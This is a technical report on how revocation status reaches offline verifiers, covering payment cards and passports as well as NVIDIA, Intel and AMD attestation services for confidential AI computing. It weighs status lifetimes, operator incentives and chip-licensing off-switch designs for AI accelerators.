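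A device can receive a new revocation list and still accept revoked certificates if its software doesn't load the list. In *Closing the Loop*, a FreeRADIUS login server kept accepting a revoked certificate until someone restarted it. The server checks on a timer whether the CA's list has changed, downloads any new version and verifies its integrity before installing it. All these steps could succeed while the running program kept using the old list in its memory, so an operator could easily miss the problem. A station that restarts only after a power cut could keep using the old list for months.

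The system's published timings don't include the wait until the login server next fetches the revocation list and restarts. Disconnecting a misbehaving device took 336 milliseconds on average, and the request to revoke its certificate took another 112, which covers only the exchange with the CA. The disconnection is still necessary because the server checks certificates only at login, so a new list doesn't end an existing session. After all four trials, the server rejected the device when it tried to reconnect, but the researchers tested only one device. An operator can check for this fault by keeping a deliberately revoked certificate and trying to log in with it after each update.

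### Health passes, passports and payment cards

Offline checking is routine for some documents that people carry. From 2021, EU countries issued COVID certificates as QR codes signed by health authorities. The checking apps stored the authorities' public keys, so a restaurant could verify a code without a connection. In 2022 the EU added a way for countries to exchange revocations of individual certificates through a central gateway, and checking apps could download the data in advance. Each entry is a 16-byte hash, so a million revocations would take 16 MB before compression. A phone would still accept a certificate revoked after its last download.

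Passport revocation lists follow a slower schedule. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets passport standards, requires each country to issue one at least every 90 days, and within 48 hours of revoking a certificate. The lists cover the keys that countries use to sign passport chips, and a single key may have signed thousands of passports. Police databases handle individual stolen passports. If a border post misses an emergency list, its old list may still appear current for almost three months.

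In European passports that store fingerprints, the chip verifies the terminal and releases the fingerprints only if the terminal has a valid certificate. The chip has no battery, clock or connection, so the system relies on terminal certificates that expire quickly, often within a month. The chip estimates the date from the newest trustworthy certificate it has seen. If thieves steal a border terminal, its certificate soon stops working on the passports of frequent travellers, but a passport unused for two years will still accept it because the chip's date is two years old.

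Bank cards limit losses instead of requiring recent status. A shop's terminal sends payments above a set amount to the bank for approval. The card counts its own offline payments and requests a connection when it reaches a limit, which caps the losses from a stolen card between connections.

Central banks want digital cash that people can pass directly from card to card. In *How to design a Public Key Infrastructure*, Rafiee and Hupel assume that a card may rarely connect after it leaves the factory. They require the card to work for its whole life without any update to the central certificates stored on it. If cards last three years, their design needs root certificates to last at least 15 years and manufacturers' certificates at least six. A card that never connects could therefore spend years accepting cards made with a stolen manufacturer's key.

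Rafiee and Hupel suggest considering stapled OCSP responses for offline payments, though these would slow each payment. The payer's card would have to connect occasionally to collect a response. Two unpowered cards have no running clock to judge the response's age, and a signed timestamp stored on either card is only as recent as that card's last connection. For banks and other online participants, Rafiee and Hupel prefer to do without technical revocation, because the central bank can disconnect an offender. The central bank can't do this when two cards exchange a payment in a place without signal.

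### Who carries the update and who wants it

The systems differ most in what happens when an update fails to arrive, and in how much practical experience supports them.

| System | Who carries the status | What happens with old status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car design | Roadside units, mobile networks and other cars | The car shows warnings from recently revoked cars | Field trial of an early version; simulations of list coverage |
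| Meters with accumulators | The utility, through other meters | Good meters may reject each other | Simulations and an 18-node test network |
| Isolated factory devices | Whoever installs the firmware | Depends on the device's policy | Expert advice |
| FreeRADIUS login server | The server's own timer | The server admits revoked devices | Laboratory test with one device |
| COVID checking apps | The checker's phone | The app accepts recently revoked certificates | Public use |
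| Passport inspection | Governments and border agencies | The border post may accept a revoked signing key | Public use |
| Digital cash cards | The payer's card, if it uses stapling | Depends on the rules for old responses | Proposed design |

Public deployments show that checkers can download data in advance and work offline on a large scale, but not how long a revocation takes to reach the last checker. The shortest delivery time, 15 seconds for cars, comes from a simulation and is measured from when the list is ready to send rather than from when someone steals a key.

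In several of these systems, whoever is responsible for the verifier benefits from the update. Drivers want fewer false alarms, utilities want to exclude tampered meters, and border agencies want to catch forged passports. The owner of a revoked car can't stop every other car from receiving the list. The main obstacles are therefore poor connections and outsiders who interfere with delivery.

A restaurant has less incentive to keep its verifier up to date, because it loses a customer when it rejects a COVID certificate. With digital cash the incentive can disappear, because two cardholders who cooperate to spend counterfeit money both gain if their cards never receive a revocation, and the central bank bears the loss. Better compression or more relays won't help if the people holding the verifier prefer to keep it out of date, as the operator of an air-gapped cluster of AI accelerators might.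 In these cases the issuer needs credentials that stop working without a new proof or renewal, and a verifier whose clock and rules the operator can't change.

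## How attestation keys are revoked today: NVIDIA's and Intel's services

Confidential computing lets a company run a secret AI model on GPUs in someone else's data centre, inside a protected virtual machine that the data centre's operator can't read. The company encrypts the model and leaves the decryption key with a key broker, a server that releases it only after a verifier has checked the machine's attestations. A thief with a copied attestation key could send the verifier a false report and get the decryption key released to an unprotected machine. The three main chip makers involved, NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, each publish revocation status for their own attestation keys.

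### What the verifier collects

Both the GPU and the processor have to attest. Intel (2026) explains that a GPU isn't a complete protected environment on its own. The protected virtual machine runs on the processor, which passes data to the GPU over an encrypted channel. A forged processor report can therefore expose the model even if the GPU and its key are genuine.

| What the verifier needs | Where it comes from | What the verifier checks |
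|---|---|---|
| The GPU's signed report and certificates | The GPU, through its driver | The signature, the nonce and a chain of certificates ending at NVIDIA |
| Reference measurements for the GPU's driver and startup firmware | NVIDIA's reference-value service | That NVIDIA signed them and that they match the report |
| The status of the certificates for the report and the measurements | NVIDIA's OCSP service | That NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them |
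| The processor's signed report | The protected virtual machine | The signature and the software that the machine started with |
| The processor's certificates, revocation list and minimum firmware version | Intel or AMD, directly or through a cache | That the key is still good and the firmware is recent enough |

Because the reference measurements have certificates too, NVIDIA can withdraw approval of a driver version through the same OCSP service that reports stolen keys.

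### NVIDIA's OCSP service

NVIDIA opened the service in July 2023 for its H100 GPU and added support for the switches that connect GPUs in August 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Releases* page. The verifier needs a response for each certificate in the chain, from the GPU's own certificate upwards.

NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a sample response that the responder signed at 05:56:09 on 11 September 2024. Its "this update" time is the same second, which suggests that the responder signs on demand, and its "next update" time is exactly 24 hours later. The sample concerns a certificate for reference measurements, so responses about GPU keys may be valid for a different period. If they also last 24 hours, a verifier that reuses a "good" response could accept a stolen key for up to a day after NVIDIA revokes it.

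Certificate expiry gives little protection against a stolen GPU key. In the sample results in Intel's guide, the GPU's certificate expires on 31 December 9999, while the certificates for the reference measurements expire in late 2027.

The nonce is optional, and NVIDIA's sample command leaves it out. The command also turns off OpenSSL's check of the response's signature. That is harmless in a demonstration, but a production verifier that used the same command would accept forged responses.

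The responder's own certificate was valid from 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026, and its "OCSP No Check" field exempts it from revocation checks. Three years is long for a certificate with this exemption, which Ito and colleagues recommend only alongside a relatively short lifetime. A thief who stole the responder's key in the first month could have signed "good" responses for almost three years, each with the correct nonce. NVIDIA could have stopped this by revoking the CA that issued the responder's certificate. But in the sample the same CA also issued the certificate for the reference measurements, so verifiers would have rejected those measurements too.

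### What the key broker learns about status

NVIDIA's verifier turns its checks into a set of results called claims, and the key broker applies its own policy to them. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* sets out the following for the GPU's certificate chain and for each of the two chains behind the reference measurements:

- the expiry date
- the overall status, which is valid, expired, invalid or revoked
- the OCSP status, which is good, revoked or unknown
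- whether the nonce in every OCSP response matched the one in the request
- whether a trusted responder signed the responses
- the reason for any revocation

An earlier version of the claims combined the certificate checks into a single true or false value for each chain. The separate claims let a broker require both a "good" status and a matching nonce.

No claim includes the "this update" time, so a broker can't limit the age of the status from the claims alone, even when the nonce matches. It would have to inspect the OCSP responses itself.

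NVIDIA's software can also store responses for reuse. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, it keeps each one until the user's time limit or the "next update" time, whichever comes first. With the sample response, a one-week limit would still keep the response for only 24 hours. Any nonce in a stored response comes from the original request, so the response can't show that anyone contacted the responder for the current attestation.

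### Certificate hold

A CA can suspend a certificate instead of revoking it permanently, which is called a certificate hold. NVIDIA puts the certificates for pre-release drivers' reference measurements on hold. Customers can look up which measurements are on hold in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a table of supported driver and firmware versions.

NVIDIA's remote verifier used to accept these drivers automatically. Since 5 December 2024, according to the service's *Releases* page, attestation has failed if a certificate is on hold, unless the client asks to allow it. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its command-line tool, nvattest, describes a similar option that is off by default. The claims include a warning if a certificate is on hold.

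NVIDIA describes the tool's option as allowing the hold status, without limiting it to drivers. If NVIDIA began using holds for suspected thefts, a developer who turned on the option to test a new driver might also accept a GPU whose own certificate NVIDIA had suspended during an investigation.

### Attestation without an internet connection

A customer can send a GPU's report to NVIDIA's remote verifier or run a verifier locally. The remote verifier requires a connection to NVIDIA for every attestation. Intel Trust Authority, which checks the processor and GPU together, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA and issues no result if NVIDIA's service is down. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, so Intel recommends that client software retry.

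Running the verifier locally removes only part of this dependence. According to Intel's guide, the local verifier still gets its reference measurements and OCSP status from NVIDIA. A developer with an H200 GPU on an isolated network reported that attestation failed because the local verifier's OCSP request timed out.

The nvattest tool can read a GPU's report from a file, so someone could carry the file out of an isolated site and check it on a connected computer. The file contains the report and the GPU's certificates but not their revocation status, so checking it inside an isolated network would still require OCSP.

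The services can also require an account. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 all its attestation services would require API keys, which identify the customer. In June 2026 Intel still described the key for NVIDIA's remote verifier as optional, but warned that requests without one might be interrupted or limited.

For isolated sites, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores reference measurements and OCSP data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as suitable for air-gapped systems, and customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. A local cache removes the need for a live connection, but it can't extend a response's "next update" date. Unless Trust Outpost customers receive responses that last longer than the 24-hour sample, someone will have to bring new ones into an air-gapped site every day.

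### Withholding the model's key

NVIDIA's reference architecture of June 2026 uses the hard-fail approach. Its *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires attestation to fail, before the broker releases a key, if any collateral is missing or expired. The verifier's error must identify the missing item, so an operator can tell an expired file from a tampered machine. Operators are supposed to test this deliberately and keep the error message as evidence.

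The tests also cover cutting off a machine by disabling the model's key at the broker. The model's provider can do this even if the chip makers have revoked nothing, and the model will then fail to decrypt when the machine next starts.

These tests cover machines that are starting up or requesting a key. A machine that already has the key could keep running the model after NVIDIA revokes its GPU's certificate, unless the operator restarts it or requires another attestation. NVIDIA gives the expected result of each test but no figures on how often expired collateral stops genuine machines.

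### Intel's lists and 30-day collateral

Intel publishes revocation lists for its processors' attestation certificates. A verifier downloads these lists with the rest of the collateral, which includes the minimum patch levels and the expected identity of the software that produces attestation reports. Intel (2023) says the collateral commonly expires after 30 days.

Many data centres store this material in a local caching service that Intel supplies. Intel's *Cache Management Flows* describes how it works without a connection:

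1. An administrator saves the machines' identifying data to a file.
2. The administrator carries the file to a connected computer.
3. That computer downloads the certificates and other collateral from Intel.
4. The administrator carries the results back and loads them into the cache.

Later updates are simpler because the machines' own certificates are long-lived. The administrator can submit an empty list of machines and fetch only the shared collateral. One trip every few weeks could keep the collateral from expiring, while responses like NVIDIA's sample would require a trip every day.

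A cache with an internet connection can also have old data. Intel lets the data centre's owner decide when to refresh expiring collateral, either on a schedule or by hand. A cache that is refreshed only when the old list expires can miss a new revocation for up to a month.

### Grace periods

Intel provides ways to delay new collateral because security updates can otherwise disrupt many genuine machines. When Intel fixes a flaw, it raises the minimum patch level, and any machine without the update becomes "out of date". Its older attestation service had the same grace period for every customer, while the current system lets each verifier or data centre choose its own.

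The simpler method is to delay updating the cache. If Intel plans to publish new collateral on 1 June, the data centre can download the existing files on 31 May and use them until they expire 30 days later, while staff update the machines. Intel's instructions for this method apply to the patch-level and software-identity files. An administrator who stopped refreshing the whole cache would also delay new revocations.

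The other method is to accept collateral after its expiry date. Intel's verification library warns when collateral has expired, but the programmer can ignore the warning. Since revocation lists are part of the collateral, a verifier that ignores every warning could keep using an old list indefinitely.

In 2023 Intel typically released updated collateral six to eight weeks after disclosing a flaw. It has since made the default grace period much longer. Scott_R_Intel's *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* describes two release schedules, "early" and "standard", set 12 months apart. The default is "standard", so a verifier that never changes the setting can treat a machine as up to date even if the machine lacks a fix Intel released 11 months earlier. Customers can also request a specific version between the two.

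This 12-month gap applies to patch levels and software identities, not to revocation lists, so a verifier could have a new revocation list and still accept old firmware.

### AMD's lists and firmware versions

AMD publishes a separate revocation list for each product line, such as its Milan, Genoa and Turin server processors. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each chip's certificate lasts seven years, and the CA certificates above it last 25.

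AMD's chip certificates all have the serial number zero, so a revocation list entry for that number would match every chip under the same CA. AMD can use its list to revoke the CA for a whole product line, but apparently not to revoke a single stolen chip key. Each certificate does include a hardware ID, so a verifier could keep its own list of blocked chips.

AMD can also replace keys through firmware updates, because the attestation key depends on both the chip and its firmware version. Suppose a thief copies a chip's key for version 28 and AMD then releases version 29. Once updated, the chip uses a new key with a new certificate. A verifier that requires version 29 will reject the stolen key because its certificate lists version 28. It will also reject every genuine machine that hasn't installed the update.

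This method doesn't help if the thief has the secret from which the chip derives its keys, because the thief may be able to derive the new key too. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, cites research by Shen and Qin, who extracted such a secret from Milan chips. It advises verifiers to check the revocation list, enforce a minimum firmware version and store a trusted copy of AMD's root certificate.

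Anjuna, a confidential computing company, makes a verifier for AMD reports that refuses attestation if it has no current revocation list. Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* gives a default maximum age for the list of 24 hours, or less if the list's "next update" date comes sooner. The 24 hours start when the verifier stores the list, so if AMD issued the list three days before the download, the verifier could use it until it was four days old.

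In an emergency, an operator can turn off Anjuna's revocation checks for up to a week, during which the verifier logs a warning at every attestation. The operator can keep the checks off longer by repeating the command before the week ends, so the limit only protects against forgetting to turn them back on.

Isolated sites can load AMD's revocation list by hand. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* explains that the verifier rejects a list if it has expired, lacks the right AMD signature or has a lower list number than the stored copy. Each machine's certificates come with its report, so the operator only needs to bring in one list for each product line. Anjuna suggests that offline sites either reload the list before it reaches the maximum age they have set, or turn off that limit and rely on AMD's "next update" date.

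### The revocation of November 2025

TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, demonstrated forged attestations signed with a genuine Intel key. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could also defeat GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the processor's protected virtual machine.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products weren't designed to resist attacks requiring physical access to the machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), dated 28 October, repeated the company's earlier position that such attacks were out of scope. But Intel still had to deal with a genuine key being used to sign false reports.

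Intel updated its revocation lists and asked verifiers on its community forum to make sure they had refreshed their list after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November. A verifier with the new list should reject the researchers' forgeries.

The researchers had supplied a sample verification tool that included a stored copy of the old list. Intel warned that this tool would keep accepting the forgeries because nobody had updated its copy. Two verifiers checking the same forged report on 10 November could therefore have reached opposite results only because they had different lists.

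The updated list arrived 12 days after Intel's October statement. A data centre that had downloaded the old list just before the update could have accepted the forgeries until about 9 December, 42 days after the statement, if the list lasted the usual 30 days. A verifier that ignored expiry dates could have accepted them even later. The researchers had reported their work to Intel, but a criminal would have kept quiet, so the delay would also have included the time needed to detect the theft.

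Intel posted its request on a forum, so delivery also depended on administrators with manually updated caches seeing the post and acting on it. Intel listed download addresses for three versions of its service. Scott_R_Intel later gave 30 April 2026 as the planned end date for two of them, so a verifier still using either after that date would need to be reconfigured to receive new lists.

Revoking a leaked key also leaves open what should happen to the machine. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod asked Intel how an owner could get a new key and how long it would take. Elod pointed out that a second-hand processor's key might have leaked months or years before the sale. As of November 2025, the question had no replies.

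### Revocations since then

As of early December 2026, none of the three companies seems to have announced another revocation of a stolen attestation key. The closest case at Intel began on 31 March 2026, when a researcher announced that he had extracted a key that protects the device-specific keys on some older, low-cost processors. Intel (2026) said that the problem didn't affect TDX, its technology for protecting whole virtual machines. Intel planned to have its attestation service refer to an updated security advisory for those processors, but it didn't announce any revoked keys.

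AMD handled another flaw through firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the minimum version that verifiers should require for each product line, such as version 29 for Milan processors.

Revocations by NVIDIA would be harder for outsiders to notice. Anyone can compare two editions of a published revocation list and find the new entries, but an OCSP responder gives the status of only the certificates in a request. NVIDIA could have revoked GPU keys, and only those who checked the affected GPUs would have noticed.

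## How recent a status a verifier of accelerators could demand

A verifier of AI accelerators has to choose *d*, the maximum age of revocation status it will accept under Li and Feigenbaum's rule. If nobody can deliver status that recent, it will refuse every machine. The shortest workable limit can be a few seconds or several weeks, depending on which side is connected and who delivers the status.

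| Arrangement | Who fetches the status | Shortest age the verifier can enforce | What refusal costs | Who could withhold an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected verifier, connected chip | The verifier, or a cache for Intel's lists | Seconds for the GPU; the cache's refresh interval for the processor | The job can't start | The chip maker, the network or the cache's operator |
| Connected verifier, site that reports at intervals | The verifier | Seconds for the status, but the report is as old as the interval | The site loses whatever the verifier supplies | The chip maker; the site can withhold only its own reports |
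| Verifier inside an air-gapped site | Someone who carries files in | The time between deliveries plus the trip | Jobs can't start or restart | The site's operator or the courier |
| Chip that checks a signed licence or firmware | The chip's owner | One licence period; no limit for firmware alone | The chip stops or slows down | The licence issuer, whose silence stops the chip; for firmware, the owner |

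### When the verifier is connected

A connected verifier can send a nonce to NVIDIA's OCSP service and reject any response that doesn't include it. An accepted response must then have been signed during the exchange, and in NVIDIA's sample the status was as recent as the signature.

The processor's status will usually be older than the accelerator's. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for data centres, Intel's terms don't let production systems request collateral, which includes the revocation list, at the moment of use. They have to keep a cache, and Intel limits the rate of requests to its service. If the cache refreshes once a day, the list is at most about a day old. The verifier has to check both the processor and the accelerator, so their combined status is only as recent as the older of the two.

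Suppose instead that a model's owner checks a remote cluster that connects only on Mondays. The owner sends nonces, receives signed reports and immediately checks each key's status. If NVIDIA revokes one of those keys on Tuesday, the owner can find out that day by rechecking Monday's certificates, without hearing from the site. But the owner can't act until the following Monday, unless the cluster needs something from the owner before then. The site can't hide the revocation and can only fail to report, which the owner would notice because the owner knows when a report is due.

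### When the verifier is behind an air gap

A verifier inside an isolated site depends on deliveries of revocation status. Suppose someone downloads 24-hour OCSP responses at noon each day and carries them in by 4 pm. The responses expire at noon the next day, four hours before the replacements arrive, so one delivery a day isn't enough. To work with daily deliveries, the verifier has to tolerate status up to 28 hours old, which is the time between deliveries plus the trip. With 24-hour responses and a four-hour trip, deliveries can be at most 20 hours apart.

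Limiting the age of status also achieves little if the verifier rarely checks it. Fortanix's *DCAP Offline Attestation* describes a product whose machines attest when they join a cluster, upgrade their software or restart after certain firmware changes, but need not attest again during normal operation. After six months of normal operation, a machine's last check could therefore be six months old, however recent the status was at the time of that check.

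The verifier needs another limit, on the time between attestations. After a revocation, a stolen key can keep working for up to

status lifetime + time between attestations.

If revocation responses are valid for 24 hours and devices attest weekly, the status a verifier relies on can be at most eight days old. Intel's processors can sign a new report whenever an outside party requests one, so enforcing this limit needs no new hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for highly secure AI data centres, calls for continuous attestation verification and a log that reveals tampering.

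### What shorter status lifetimes save

The next table compares NVIDIA's 24-hour sample response with Intel's 30-day collateral. It covers a verifier that fetched the revocation status just before the revocation and reuses it for as long as it can. It leaves out publication delays and the wait for the next attestation.

| Time to detect the theft and revoke | Window with 24-hour responses | Window with 30-day collateral | Reduction |
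|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 5 days | 34 days | 85% |
| 30 days | 31 days | 60 days | 48% |
| 200 days | 201 days | 230 days | 13% |

The shorter lifetime always cuts 29 days from the window. That is most of the window if the company discovers the theft quickly, but it makes little difference if the theft goes unnoticed for months.

The November 2025 revocation fits either description, depending on when the count begins. Intel issued its updated list on 9 November, 12 days after its public statement. A verifier with 30-day collateral could have accepted the forgeries for 42 days after the statement, and one with 24-hour responses for 13 days.

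But the researchers had told Intel about their attack in April, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel's new list came at least 193 days later, counting from the last day of April. On that count, the full window would have been 223 days with 30-day collateral and 194 days with 24-hour responses, which is 13% shorter.

The longer count may be unfair to Intel, because the researchers reported a method of extracting keys, and Intel may not have known until much later which key to revoke. Companies also commonly keep such reports secret until the researchers publish. A criminal wouldn't have told Intel anything, though, so revocation could easily take longer after a real theft.

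Some of Intel's status lasts much longer than 30 days. Automata, which sells a service for managing this collateral, says the list that covers Intel's CA certificates lasts one year. The sample in Intel's guide has dates a year apart, 3 April 2023 and 2 April 2024. If someone stole the key of one of those CAs, a verifier with an old copy of the list could keep accepting forged certificates for up to a year. That theft would be far worse than the loss of one processor's key, because the thief could create certificates for machines that don't exist.

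### How large a list of revoked accelerators would be

A published list of revoked GPU keys would suit isolated sites better than NVIDIA's OCSP responses, since one file would cover every GPU they might receive.

Such a list would be small. The certificate in NVIDIA's sample has an eight-byte serial number. An entry in a plain CRL, including the serial number, a revocation date and the format's markers, takes about 28 bytes, or 42 with a reason code. The names, dates and signature add about 300 bytes, judging by the empty list in Intel's guide. The table assumes three million accelerators, and its last column gives the theoretical minimum size of an exact compressed list.

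| Share revoked | Entries | Plain list | Plain list with reasons | Compressed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 84 kB | 126 kB | 4.3 kB |
| 1% | 30,000 | 840 kB | 1.26 MB | 30 kB |

Even the largest of these would fit on a 1990s floppy disk. If NVIDIA had to revoke half of the three million keys, the plain list with reasons would be 63 MB, which still fits easily on a memory stick. Separate OCSP responses would take more room. Each is about 900 bytes, so a site with 100,000 GPUs would need 90 MB of them for every delivery.

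The revocation list's size would matter only if the accelerator had to store the list in its own protected memory, which may have room for just a few hundred bits. The accelerator could avoid this by reading a signed list from ordinary storage and keeping only the latest list number in protected memory.

### The operator who runs the cache

Size is a small obstacle, so it matters more whether the site's operator passes updates on. The operator usually controls delivery. Intel expects the data centre to run the cache, and NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* assigns the collateral connection or local cache to the platform operator and its security team. But a customer may want attestation because it doesn't trust that operator.

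Suppose a site's collateral expires after 30 days and its rules require staff to refresh it every week. An honest operator who follows the rule never has a revocation list more than a week old, and the machines keep running even if staff miss three deliveries in a row. An operator who wants to keep a revoked machine in service can skip the same deliveries and use the old list for the full 30 days. Only the expiry date limits that operator, and only if the operator can't change the verifier's clock or tell it to ignore expired files. A verifier that rejected lists more than eight days old would hold both operators to nearly the same limit.

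The concern that operators might hold back revocation lists rests mostly on their incentives, and no operator seems to have been caught doing it. Operators do have honest reasons to delay new patch requirements, though opinions differ on how long a delay is reasonable. Some software vendors wanted longer grace periods from Intel, while others wanted none.

The verifier also depends on the chip maker's willingness to cooperate. An isolated site needs an agreement with NVIDIA to cache its responses through Trust Outpost, and the operator's cooperation won't help if the maker hasn't revoked the key.

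### Licences that run out

An operator loses nothing by continuing to use an old revocation list. Offline licensing would change that, because a chip would run only while it had a current licence. The owner would have to fetch each new licence, much as Rivest wanted certificate holders to supply recent evidence. The regulator could shut down a stolen or smuggled chip simply by not renewing its licence.

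Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that existing chips might support with new firmware. The regulator signs a small file that contains the chip's device ID, a licence ID and a number of clock cycles. The chip then follows these steps:

1. At startup, it looks for a stored licence with its own device ID, a valid signature and a licence ID higher than any it has used.
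2. If it finds none, it requests a licence and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence ID and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as it works and looks for another licence when the allowance reaches zero.

In Petrie's example, a licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in 7.7 days. For an air-gapped site, the owner could collect the device IDs, email them to the regulator and carry the licences back.

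The chip doesn't need to know the date, because the licence limits use rather than time. But unused licences never expire, so an owner could save them. An owner with ten saved licences could run the chip for 77 days after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more licences, they require a signed report showing that the chip has used its earlier ones.

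The chip also needs somewhere to record the licences it has used. Petrie considers fuses, links that a chip can change only once, and guesses that current chips may have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses, uses one per licence and has to last five years, each licence must run for at least 18 days. Switching the chip off also wastes the rest of its current licence, so frequent restarts would use up the fuses sooner. A chip without suitable memory could instead, at each startup, generate a random request for the regulator to sign.

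### Firmware that the maker has withdrawn

A chip that checks signed firmware has its own revocation problem, because the signature on a version remains valid after the manufacturer finds a flaw in it. The manufacturer can release a new version that raises the minimum version the chip will accept, but someone has to install it. Petrie warns that chips without the update could keep running the flawed version indefinitely.

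*SL5 Standard for AI Security* extends signature checks beyond firmware to all code that runs on accelerators in areas holding model weights. Withdrawing approval of a flawed program would therefore raise the same difficulty more often. Licences could help, because a regulator could renew them only for chips whose attestations showed the new minimum version. An owner who ignored the update would then lose use of the chip within one licence period.

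Later proposals use licences for broader purposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a plan for pausing large training runs worldwide. Such a pause would take effect only as chips used up the licences they already had. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people affected by an AI agent pledge support for or against it in each period, and the result would decide whether the agent receives another licence. Each licence has an expiry date as well as a computing budget. The date would stop owners from saving licences for later, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

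### A nonce from every part of the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that needs neither a clock nor a permanent record. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an essential function of the chip, such as addition or data routing.

A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit random nonce, which the owner sends to an authorising body. That body signs a licence for the nonce, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set number of operations to its allowance and counts down. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

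An old licence is useless because the next nonce will be different. Petrie estimates a chance of about 10⁻²⁵ that a new nonce matches an earlier one, assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years. If each licence covered half a day of full use, a chip would stop within half a day of its last renewal. The authorising body would have to ration licences, since each one adds to the allowance.

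Using many blocks makes tampering harder, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

Renewing licences takes more data than distributing a revocation list. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kB of nonces per renewal, so a site with 100,000 chips that renewed twice a day would send about 2 GB a day. The licences coming back could be several times larger if every block received its own signature. A revocation list for the same site would be around 1 MB, and the site wouldn't have to send anything out.

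Anyone who stole the authorising body's private key could license any chip with the matching public key built in, and nobody could tell those chips to stop accepting the stolen key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. These measures would limit the damage, but they wouldn't let anyone revoke a key in a chip that had already left the factory.

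### What refusal costs a data centre

A site loses one machine when a verifier rejects one revoked key, but every machine that attests can fail at once when shared collateral expires. Automata warns that a single missing or expired file can go unnoticed until a service that depends on it breaks.

Suppose a site rents out 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, so a day without them costs $480,000. If missing status stops the site for one day every two years, and a thief with a revoked key would otherwise succeed once every 20 years, hard-fail prevents one theft for every ten lost days. It is worthwhile if a theft would cost more than $4.8 million. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) states that leading developers each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so the theft of a leading model could easily cost more than that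 threshold.

The calculation is less favourable to the operator, who loses rent when status is missing, while the model's owner suffers any theft. A contract could correct this by making the operator pay for a theft that current status would have prevented, or making the owner pay for the days lost.

With licences built into chips, a refusal would be more disruptive because it could stop a job partway through. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even rare false alerts can cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. The security blocks would multiply this risk. If each of 100,000 chips had 1,000 blocks, and each block renewed its licence twice a day, the blocks would process 200 million licences daily. If one in a million failed, any of the 200 daily failures could spoil a chip's calculations. Retrying would fix temporary faults, but a permanently faulty block would disable its chip.

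Petrie's main answer to outages is to make licences last for days, giving operators time to restore a broken connection. Operators could also send nonces and licences by satellite or carry them on storage devices. However, longer licences give an unauthorised user the same extra days, and they don't help after a power cut, when every block's allowance returns to zero. Each chip would then stay idle until new licences for its own blocks arrived. A power cut is less disruptive under the firmware design because the chip can use a licence stored in advance.

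A refusal can slow the chip instead of stopping it completely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU without a licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. Staff could still run tests and request a new licence, but a large training job would effectively stop.

### Isolation and outside control

Many leading developers want to isolate their data centres to protect model weights, and O'Gara and colleagues think licensing schemes should allow for this where possible. Operators have less reason to object to incoming files, which they can inspect, than to outgoing ones. If a data centre sent out two gigabytes of random-looking numbers a day, an insider could hide stolen data in them. Stealing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take 500 days, but stealing passwords and research notes would take seconds.

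The operator could limit this by letting out only the expected number of nonces. An insider who replaced real nonces with stolen data would receive licences that no block could use, so the chips would stop. The limit wouldn't detect a tampered chip that hid data in the nonces it generated, so the operator would also have to trust the chip's design and manufacture.

Operators and governments may also object to the authorising body's power. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which had a backdoor for US government agencies and was never widely used because of privacy and security concerns. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, since many countries would refuse to let one government switch off their computers. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would spread that power, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement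 in detail.

The rule for missing signatures also matters. If chips stop unless several governments sign each renewal, one government may be able to stop them by refusing to sign. If a majority of signatures is enough, a country outside the majority can still lose its computing power.

### What a verifier could require now

Existing products support the demands at the top of this table, but those lower down need either other parties' agreement or chips that nobody sells yet.

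| Demand | Existing support | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU status signed within seconds | NVIDIA's OCSP service, for connected verifiers | Nothing |
| An Intel list no more than a day old | A cache that refreshes daily | A contract, if someone else runs the cache |
| Regular attestation of running machines | Processors that can sign a report on request | Software that requests it, and a contract to act on failures |
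| GPU status inside an air-gapped site | NVIDIA's Trust Outpost | An agreement with NVIDIA and frequent deliveries |
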